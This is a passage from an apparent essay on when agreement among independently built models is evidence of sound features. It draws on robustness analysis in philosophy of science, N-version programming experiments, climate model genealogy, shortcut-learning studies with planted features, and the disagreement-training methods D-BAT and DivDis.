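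Witnesses who misread a number plate make largely unrelated mistakes, but networks trained on the same scans all learn to reduce the same error on the same examples, so every run tends toward a shortcut that is easy to extract and lowers that error. The hospital cue in the X-ray study was probably a shortcut of this kind, and experiments with planted features have found cases where one shortcut dominated. But the runs that D'Amour and colleagues compared sometimes relied on different shortcuts. Whether unsound solutions vary between runs therefore has to be tested, and the result can differ from one dataset to the next.

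### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar question since the 1960s. They call a result robust if different methods lead to it.

The idea came from population biology. A faithful model of an evolving population might need a hundred simultaneous equations that no one could solve, with too many quantities to measure. Biologists therefore make false simplifications in their models, and a result may come from these instead of the biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, the results probably do not depend on the details of any one model.

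Levins described three models that all imply that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. One has two distinct environments, another has a continuous range, and the third includes simple genetics. He also gave an example of misleading agreement. The standard equation for population growth and a model of many predators and prey both imply that a population with a higher intrinsic growth rate will be smaller on average. But in both models a higher growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect nobody intended when defining the rate. Adding some outside predation to the standard equation can reverse the result.

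Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to senses, instruments and experiments. He reasoned that several methods, like independent witnesses, are much less likely to all fail than any one of them is. He also warned that people can easily assume independence where there is none, and that even the best investigators can miss the mistake for a long time.

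His main case concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all the mathematical models of the time implied that it rarely matters. Then the biologist Wade tested it on flour beetles and found that selection between groups could overpower selection between individuals. When he examined twelve of the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which on its own made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups.

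Wimsatt thinks the modelers made the same mistakes because they shared a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. They had not conspired, and some of them were sympathetic to group selection. Inductive bias could similarly lead separately trained networks in an ensemble to the same unsound solution, because their common design and training method make that solution easy to find.

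Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected Levins's method. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains their objection. If at least one model in a set is true, anything that all of them imply is also true. But the shared result may be false if all the models are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true. Yet biologists wanted the method because all their models contained false idealizations. Orzack and Sober suspected that Levins was trying to confirm claims about nature without observing it.

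Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that a model can be partly true. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V, which differs. If C implies the result when combined with every plausible V, then C implies it regardless of which V is right. Agreement shows that the result depends on the core, but observation is needed to test whether the core is true.

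For networks that differ only in their seeds, the core consists of the scans, labels, architecture and training method, and the seed is the variable part. If enough of these networks agree, their answer probably follows from the core rather than the seed. But the core may include a dataset in which pneumonia correlates with a token, so the networks could agree by relying on the token. Levins's reply defends robustness analysis well, but it also explains why agreement across seeds cannot establish that a feature is sound.

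Orzack and Sober's complaint about ignoring observation does not quite fit the ten networks, because they learn from real scans, although they all learn from the same ones.

Weisberg himself treats robust results as conditional. Several models of predators and prey imply that a pesticide that kills both will leave more prey relative to predators. This holds even when modelers add a limit on the prey population, which removes the endless oscillations of the simplest model. Weisberg concludes that if a real population has the structure these models share, and nothing else interferes, the pesticide will have this effect. Applying the result to a particular lake still requires finding out whether the lake has that structure.

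Harris writes in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that philosophers still disagree about what Levins's slogan means and whether it is true. Lehtinen responds to a 2025 objection that accounts of robustness treat tautologies as evidence. If a model implies a result, that implication is a truth of logic. Standard probability theory assigns such truths a probability of 1 from the start, so discovering one should not change anyone's beliefs. Lehtinen argues that robustness can still confirm a result indirectly, without making it highly probable.

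### Different methods with a shared weak point

Experiments can share a hidden core just as models can. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe the mesosome, a structure that biologists thought they had discovered inside bacteria. In 1960 Fitz-James reported seeing it under both electron and light microscopes, and after preserving the bacteria in several ways. Others purified it and spent years trying to work out its function. Most scientists eventually decided that it was an artifact. Fitz-James's various observations had shared a technique for preparing samples. According to Stegenga and Menon, Hudson has argued that the scientists who changed their minds put more weight on one method they considered reliable than on agreement among several.

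A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it shares a weak point. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty ran six kinds of test on a substance that turns harmless bacteria into dangerous ones, and all six indicated that it was DNA. Critics pointed out that every test used the same purified extract, which might contain a trace of protein too small for the available chemical tests to detect, and that this protein might be the cause. This was a fair criticism of the evidence, but the substance was DNA. Likewise, ten networks trained on one dataset may all use the state of the lung, even though their agreement is weak evidence that they do.

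Stegenga and Menon also show that sources can fail to reinforce each other however different they are. In one of their invented cases, half of the suspects in a murder are from La Jolla, a district of San Diego. Of these suspects, 60% have blond hair, compared with 40% of the others, and the percentages for type A blood are the same. A blond hair at the crime scene is therefore evidence that the killer is from La Jolla, and so is a drop of type A blood. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together are evidence that the killer is not from La Jolla. Hair and blood tests have almost nothing in common, but their results here are not conditionally independent.

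They do not see a well-established shared assumption as a problem. Two microscopes may both depend on the same theory of optics without this casting doubt on what they show. By the same reasoning, labels shared between networks are less of a problem if specialists have carefully checked them.

### What a new source can rule out

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is the jittery motion that the botanist Robert Brown saw in 1827 in pollen grains floating in water. Brown first thought the motion might be peculiar to the plant he was studying, but he saw it in other pollens too. A sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter could still have explained it, until he saw the same motion in powdered minerals. Physicists later attributed it to the molecules of the liquid.

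These experiments were very similar. A fault in the way Brown suspended the particles could have misled him every time, so if one experiment was misleading, the others probably were too. Each still added something because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Schupbach defines useful diversity this way. A new source counts if we would expect the same result from it under the favored hypothesis but a different result under some remaining rival. How much it counts depends on how plausible that rival was and how well the rival explained the earlier results.

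Schupbach does not discuss neural networks, but his test is easy to apply to them. Suppose one network gives a particular pattern of answers on several hundred unlabelled scans, including some on which the patch and the token conflict. Its developer considers five explanations:

- The network uses the state of the lung (30%).
- The pattern is an accident of this training run (20%).
- It comes from a quirk of this architecture (10%).
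- The network uses the token (30%).
- It uses the framing produced by portable machines, which many hospitals use for their sickest patients (10%).

The developer then trains more networks, and each reproduces the pattern. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each new agreement rules out one explanation and would be certain if any of the others were true.

| New network that agrees | Explanation it rules out | Probability of the lung afterwards |
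|---|---|---|
| Same data and architecture, new seed | Accident of one run | 37.5% |
| Same data, different architecture | Quirk of the first architecture | 43% |
| Trained at a third hospital without tokens | Token | 75% |

The first new seed raises the probability from 30% to 37.5%, and a hundred more would not change it further. All of them would reproduce the pattern if the token explained it, so their agreement is not evidence against that explanation. In practice, the additional seeds would provide slightly more evidence, because a few runs might agree by accident.

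A different architecture helps only if it cannot easily use the suspected shortcut. Most image networks can detect a white mark, so switching between them does not rule out the token as the shortcut. In the task with stars and moons, a convolutional network could not use the position of the shape. If it gave the same answers as the simpler network when someone moved the shapes, position could not explain the agreement.

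The network from the third hospital is the most useful in this example because it could not have learned that tokens go with pneumonia. If it agrees with the original network on scans where the token and the lungs conflict, the developer can conclude without labels that the original network is probably not using the token. Agreement on scans where the token and the lungs point to the same diagnosis would not help, since the two networks would agree there whether or not the original network used the token. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the new network might have learned a shortcut of its own.

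Data from a new source cannot rule out a shortcut that both sources share. If the third hospital also uses portable machines for its sickest patients, the framing still has a 25% probability of being the explanation. Agreement with another company's language model can likewise rule out a quirk of the first company's private data, but not a misleading regularity in web text that both models learned from.

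Stegenga and Menon still defend conditional independence as one good account of independent evidence, though they admit that scientists can seldom tell whether it holds. Schupbach's test is easier to use, since it requires only listing the rival explanations and working out what each would lead one to expect. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account for models, as opposed to experiments. One difficulty for networks is that the list of rivals may be incomplete. The developer above listed the token and the framing because someone had already thought of them. A shortcut missing from the list might persist across every new seed, architecture and hospital, and the 75% would then be too high.

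## Experience with independently written programs and climate models

Engineers who build flight controls and railway signals have long had to decide how far to trust computers that agree. Running several copies of one program doesn't protect against a mistake in it, because every copy has the mistake. In 1978 computer scientists proposed N-version programming instead. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. Some supporters also thought they could test software inexpensively by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and treating every output on which the versions agreed as correct. Both ideas depend on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

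### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter the same mistakes out of all the programs.

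Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so about 127 times. Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

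The common mistakes were not confined to one university. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This second mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code was different. Knight and Leveson later found that mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same inputs. The overlap between two programs' failures is therefore only a rough guide to whether they share a mistake.

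### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. They also pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams each used a different programming language. Of the 82 faults those teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

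In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not reported how often the programs failed together, so its results could not show independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. The students had tested their programs before submitting them, and the 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment.

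Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The criticism that the experiments used students is harder to dismiss, but it applies to the UCLA experiments too. One participant in the 1986 study had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program's failures still correlated with those of a program written by a student who had none.

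Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this one problem, and voting still appeared to improve reliability in their data. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that majority votes among three of the 27 versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

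### Why separate work does not make failures independent

It is natural to look for a leak when isolated programmers fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that none is needed. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write from a given specification, and let t(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability t(x)². For any particular input, then, their failures are independent. The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of t(x)² over all inputs, and

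mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail, which is very unlikely for any real task. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, however strictly the programmers were kept apart. One program's failure suggests that the input is difficult, which raises the probability that the next program fails too.

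Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A typical program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but here they both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. The table compares this case with two others that have the same average failure rate.

| Which inputs cause failures | Two programs both fail | Ten programs all fail |
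|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.5% of programs | 0.0025% | Practically never |
| 1% of inputs defeat half of all programs | 0.25% | 0.001% |
| 0.5% of inputs defeat every program | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The individual programs are equally reliable in all three rows, so a developer could not tell from their test scores which row applies. Eckhardt and Lee also give a milder example, in which the average program fails on one input in 5,000 and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but in this example it takes seventeen.

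The model explains joint failures but is little help in predicting them, because estimating t(x) would require many programs for the same task. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure how often their particular programs fail together. By their figures, 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and halving that failure rate doubles the number of tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

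### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, t_A(x) or t_B(x), and the chance that a program of each kind fails on the same input is:

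mean of t_A × mean of t_B + covariance of t_A and t_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs written by different methods can fail together less often than independent ones would. This happens when the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. In the earlier example, suppose the second method also has 1% of inputs that defeat half its programs. If these are entirely different inputs, the two programs never fail together. If half of them are the same, joint failures fall from 0.25% to 0.125% of inputs, still fifty times the independent rate.

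It is unclear how often the covariance is negative in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive in the data from the 1986 experiment and negative in another experiment, which they describe as rather contrived. If one method is worse than the other, two programs written with the better method can fail together less often than one written with each, even if the worse method leads to quite different mistakes.

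### Programs written by language models

Writing 27 versions of a program used to be too expensive for almost anyone, but language models have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, language models that can write, run and correct programs. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

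Some of the programs were more similar than the average suggests. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs came from different companies' agents or were in different programming languages. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle. In that case, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter and is smaller than the other. The wrong formula therefore works much like a shortcut, and obtuse triangles are the separating inputs.

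Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Where the specification is ambiguous, such as on how to compare angles that are almost equal, a "failure" may only mean that a program implements a different reading from the reference program. The circle is a plain mistake. The models may have picked it up from similar training text, which the paper lists as a possible confounder, or it may just be an easy mistake to make. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

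Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all individual failures, and voting is good at removing an outlier like this. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, so the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as the programs in the main cluster did alone.

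A second study covers many more tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. Majority votes among five programs raised the share that passed every remaining test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. No combination of models did better than the best single model.

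Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying flaw. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Models that make different errors can still rely on the same unsound reasoning.

Most of the twelve models were small or already old in 2026, and the stronger ones failed less like the others, so newer models might do better. Both studies also calculate the expected overlap as if all test inputs were equally hard. Some of the excess overlap is therefore the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, and would have appeared even if the models shared nothing but the task.

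### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate modelers rarely start from scratch, as the programmers did, because a model of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice takes years to build. Research centers reuse parts of their own earlier models and borrow code from each other. Scientists often average the projections of a few dozen models and treat the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty.

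Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similar their simulated temperatures or rainfall were. The result resembled a family tree in which models from the same institution, or with versions of the same atmospheric component, were close together. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that most models in the next generation were still closely tied to their predecessors.

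Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 models in simulating the twentieth-century climate. They estimated that the 24 contained about as much information as eight independent models. By the Kish formula, an average correlation of only 0.09 between the models' errors would be enough to reduce 24 models to the equivalent of eight. Counting only one model per research center would not have fixed the problem of shared errors, since models from different centers also had similar errors.

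Philosophers disagree about how strongly agreement between climate models supports a prediction. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) considered several arguments for trusting a prediction about future climate because the models of the time agreed on it, and found that the conditions these arguments require were not met. Modelers everywhere have limited computing power and the same gaps in their knowledge, so their models might agree on a prediction even if it were false.

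In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, Elisabeth Lloyd (2015) argues that agreement among models can count as confirming evidence. Her main example is a group of climate models that differ in many assumptions but all include the warming effect of greenhouse gases and reproduce the warming of the twentieth century. She argues that their agreement supports greenhouse gases as the cause, especially because scientists have separate evidence for many of the assumptions that differ.

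Parker's and Lloyd's positions are more compatible than they first appear. Parker asks what agreement alone adds to a prediction that nobody can check yet. The models Lloyd discusses agree with observations as well as with each other, and their common core is a known physical mechanism. Without those observations, her argument would have the same problem as Levins's defense of robustness, because agreement would show only that a result follows from what the models share.

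### From programs to trained networks

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to trained networks almost unchanged. The population is now every network that a training procedure could produce with different seeds, and t(x) is the share of them that get input x wrong. For example, 40% of the networks might misread a blurred scan because the disease is hard to see. Nearly all of them might misread a scan with a metal token and clear lungs because they learned to use the token. Both scans make t vary and so increase joint failures, but only the second involves a shortcut. Correlated errors alone therefore do not show that networks share an unsound feature. Developers can estimate t(x) by training more networks, which is usually much easier than hiring more programmers.

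Neural networks can also share ancestry. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights, or language models trained on each other's outputs, are more like climate models with a common atmospheric component than like the students' independently written programs.

The comparison is weakest in the information the builders had. The students had a specification that defined the correct output for every input, and Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common mistakes came from flaws in it. A careful programmer could get everything right, and some did. A network has only examples, which may not determine whether it should detect the disease or the token. Language models that write code fall in between, because they receive a specification but learned to interpret it from text that many of them share.

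A shared mistake is also easier to find in a program than in a network. Ron and colleagues could read the code and see which formula it used for the circle, but nobody can read a network's weights in this way.

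## Experiments with planted features

To find out which features networks tend to rely on, researchers can build a dataset in which they know every feature that predicts the label. They train networks on it and then check which of those features the networks use in their answers.

### The shuffling test

Suppose every X-ray in a dataset shows a lung and a corner that may contain a metal token, and each of the two predicts the diagnosis perfectly. To find out which one a network uses, a researcher can randomly swap the corners among the test scans. The corners look as natural as before but no longer carry information about the diagnosis. If accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the network was using only the corner. If it stays at 100%, the network was ignoring the corner. Anything in between suggests that the network used both. The researcher can then restore the corners and swap the lungs.

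When half of the patients are ill, shuffling gives about half of the scans a corner that conflicts with the lung, so a test set with no separating inputs becomes one where about half are separating. Some researchers leave the planted feature out instead. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added cues to four standard image datasets at positions that depended on the label, and compared accuracy on test sets with and without the cues.

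### A digit and a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, set the pattern for these experiments. They made 50,000 training images by joining a handwritten digit to a small color photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck.

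Four common image-recognition architectures (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) all reached an AUC of 1.0 after training. AUC here is the area under a precision-recall curve, and guessing scores about 0.5 when the classes are equally common. Shuffling the digits cut the AUC to about 0.5, while shuffling the photographs changed nothing. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result. The photographs could be learned on their own, since GoogLeNet was right 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

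Comparing these four networks would not reveal their mistakes to someone who wanted to recognize vehicles. Given a truck joined to a zero, all four would almost always answer "car", about as confidently as on a normal image.

Shah and colleagues also used artificial data in which they could define a feature's simplicity exactly, as the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut is enough. A "slab" feature alternates between the classes in bands, and five bands need four cuts. When the data contained one linear feature and 249 slabs, all perfectly predictive, the networks relied only on the linear feature. Without it, they learned the slabs and still reached 100% accuracy. The preference for the simpler feature held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. For fully connected networks,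 it also held with three optimizers and four activation functions (the simple formulas applied inside a network's units).

### Two ensembles with the same test score

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues compared two ensembles of small, independently trained networks. One ensemble learned from data with a single linear feature and many seven-band slabs. The slabs predicted the label perfectly, but the linear feature carried no information on half of the examples, so a network that used it alone could be right only 75% of the time. Every network still relied on the linear feature. They all misclassified the same inputs, so combining three, five or ten of them left the accuracy at 75%.

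The other ensemble learned from data with only five-band slabs, all equally simple and perfectly predictive. Networks with different starting weights learned different slabs. Because the training set was small, each network again reached only about 75% accuracy, but their mistakes differed. Combining five networks improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and combining ten improved it by about 20. This is about as well as independent voters would do. By Condorcet's reasoning, if each voter is right 75% of the time, a majority of five is right about 90% of the time and a majority of ten about 95% (breaking ties with a coin).

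| | One easy but noisy feature | Several equally easy features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one network | 75% | about 75% |
| Features that different runs use | The same one | Different ones |
| Accuracy of ten networks combined | 75% | about 95% |
| Likelihood ratio when ten networks agree | 3, the same as for one | about 59,000, if their errors are independent |

These two results bear on the witness analogy because the networks were equally isolated in both ensembles, yet whether their errors were independent depended on the data. Where one feature was clearly the easiest, wrong solutions did not scatter as the analogy requires.

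A developer who took agreement as a sign of good features would also choose the wrong ensemble. The individual test scores are about the same, but the networks that share the noisy feature agree more often than the networks that use perfectly predictive slabs.

The noisy feature is as reliable in the test data as in training, so it is not strictly a shortcut, only a worse feature than the ones the networks ignored. The networks were also very small, with two layers of 100 units, and features in real data are rarely either equally easy to learn or so clearly ranked. Shah and colleagues suggest that ordinary ensembles that improve accuracy in practice may do so by combining several simple, noisy features, such as color and texture, without any network learning a complex one such as shape.

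### When networks use the harder feature

Later work found that the preference for simple features is less absolute than the digit experiment suggests. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reused the digits and photographs and found that networks do respond to the photograph when only their top-ranked components are used. The networks therefore contained some information about vehicles, even though their normal answers did not depend on it.

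Changing the training method can also change which feature a network uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar images with ten classes, and a standard network classified the photographs no better than chance. The researchers searched for activation functions that favored the photographs and found one that shifted the network towards them. But the search needed validation images in which the photograph decided the label, so someone had to know in advance which half mattered. The network was also still less accurate on photographs than one trained on unambiguous examples.

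*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) planted a single pixel that indicated the label in images of digits and compared two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights. When the pixel was faint, models trained with stochastic gradient descent could do better than those trained with Muon, because they relied mainly on the digit. When the pixel was bright, models trained with stochastic gradient descent relied mainly on the pixel, while those trained with Muon learned both features at once and did better. An ensemble trained with both optimizers might therefore reveal some shortcuts that retraining with new random seeds would not.

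The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training to compressing the labels into as few bits as possible. The total includes the bits needed to describe a rule and those needed to correct its errors. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits and is right 95% of the time, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the simple rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex rule becomes the better choice after about 3,500 examples. If both rules are always right, the simple one is the better choice however much data there is, as in the experiment with digits and photographs. On partly artificial data, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this account predicts.

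In the 2020 study, networks did not switch to the perfectly predictive slabs even when the linear feature was only 95% predictive, they had 40,000 training examples, and the search covered 180 combinations of training settings. But *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found that two very different architectures, a simple multilayer network and a transformer (the design behind most language models), both came to use the better of two features in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. The features were parities, which depend on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. In this experiment, the architectures did agree when they used the better feature, perhaps because the two features were closer in difficulty than a line and a set of slabs.

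In a harder version, Paren combined five easy parities that were each right 60% of the time with one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the always-right parity once it spanned ten or more bits, unless the other parities were extremely easy. When every training step used new examples, the multilayer network improved and the transformer often did worse, so two architectures can share a failure at one amount of data and not at another. The comparison is rough because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.

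### Real images on which architectures share a shortcut

Experiments with planted features don't show whether several architectures also prefer the same worse feature in data that wasn't designed to test this. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that they do in images whose content lies in fine texture: slides of bowel tissue, samples of cloth, types of ground, and a mixture of real and AI-generated pictures.

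Researchers split each image into low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the picture such as shading or camera effects, and high frequencies, which are fine detail. A trained ResNet-50 got most of its accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies. When the researchers removed these from both the training and the test images and retrained the network, its accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. The fine detail was therefore the better guide, but the network had not made full use of it while the gradual changes were available. These gradual changes are a real counterpart to the noisy linear feature.

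MobileNet-V3 and two vision transformers gave similar results, as did ResNet-50 with other optimizers and training settings. The team repeated the experiments with three seeds. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by only 0.6%, so the effect depends on the kind of image.

The shared preference for low frequencies mattered more when conditions changed. Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, and training without the lowest frequencies recovered up to 40%. The members of an ensemble of these four architectures would probably have failed together in the fog. However, Şirin and colleagues did not compare the architectures' errors image by image, and two networks can both rely on low frequencies while using different cues within them.

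Shuffling is difficult on real data because features are rarely in separate parts of the input. Sometimes researchers can instead make a change that should not affect the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) used this approach to test a model that predicts which of two search algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the scores they find, so stretching the scale of the scores does not change their behavior. But the model's R², the share of the variation it explains, fell from 0.85 on the original problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to information that stretching does not change had an R² of 0.45 on both.

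### Training networks to disagree

If ordinary training leads every run to the same easy feature, a developer can train a second network to behave differently from the first. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do this with a method called D-BAT. It needs labelled training data and a separate set of unlabelled inputs. After the first network has trained normally, the second learns to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. It minimizes:

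L(h₂) + α · A(h₁, h₂)

L(h₂) is the second network's error on the labelled data, and α sets how much disagreement counts. A(h₁, h₂) is the penalty for agreement, which for each unlabelled input is:

−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "pneumonia". The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that they would disagree if each drew its answer at random with those probabilities. If both give 90%, that chance is 18% and the penalty is 1.7. If the second gives 10% instead, the chance is 82% and the penalty is 0.2.

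Suppose the first network uses the token, and the unlabelled scans include tokens beside healthy patients. A second network that also used the token would be penalised for agreeing with the first on these scans. If it uses the lungs instead, it can fit the training labels and still disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues proved this for a simple case. If two yes-or-no features both predict the label perfectly in the training data, and the unlabelled inputs cover the combinations missing from that data, the second network learns the feature that the first ignored.

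Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a similar method, DivDis, at about the same time. It trains several "heads", final layers that share the rest of one network but give separate answers. The heads f₁, f₂ and so on minimize:

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ)

L is again the error on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs, which is how much one answer reveals about the other. R penalizes a head for giving nearly every unlabelled input the same answer, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on I and R.

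DivDis uses mutual information because two heads can give opposite answers while using the same features. If one head always reverses the other's answer, they disagree on every input, but their mutual information is high because each answer can be predicted exactly from the other. If two heads used unrelated features and each answered "pneumonia" on half of the scans, they would agree on half of the scans and have zero mutual information.

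Once the heads differ, a person labels a few of the inputs on which they disagree most, and the method keeps the head that classifies them correctly. On the images of digits and photographs, one label was enough to pick the better head. Heat maps showed that one head used the digit and the other the photograph.

Lee and colleagues also ran a test with bird photographs. In the training data, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, below chance, because the background was misleading there. Using labels to choose between the two networks raised this only to 36.0%, so apparently neither had learned enough about the birds to do well. DivDis scored 82.4%.

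Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on six datasets, three with planted features and three without. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two networks when the unlabelled inputs came from the same source as the test inputs.

| Images | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose color also gives the label | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit joined to a picture of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
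| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Birds with matching backgrounds in most pictures | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Household objects in different styles | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |

The gains are largest where ordinary networks fail completely, but the improvement on tissue slides suggests that the problem also occurs in real medical data. DivDis reached 90.4% in its own test on these slides, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data.

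### What surviving agreement rules out

Both methods use disagreement to find better features, but they also suggest a stricter test of agreement. If a second network is trained to disagree with the first and still gives the same answer, a developer might trust that answer more. The table shows when the two networks would still agree for the lung and the token. It assumes that the unlabelled scans include separating inputs, that training finds a disagreeing solution whenever an easily learned one exists, and that ordinary runs always find the same feature.

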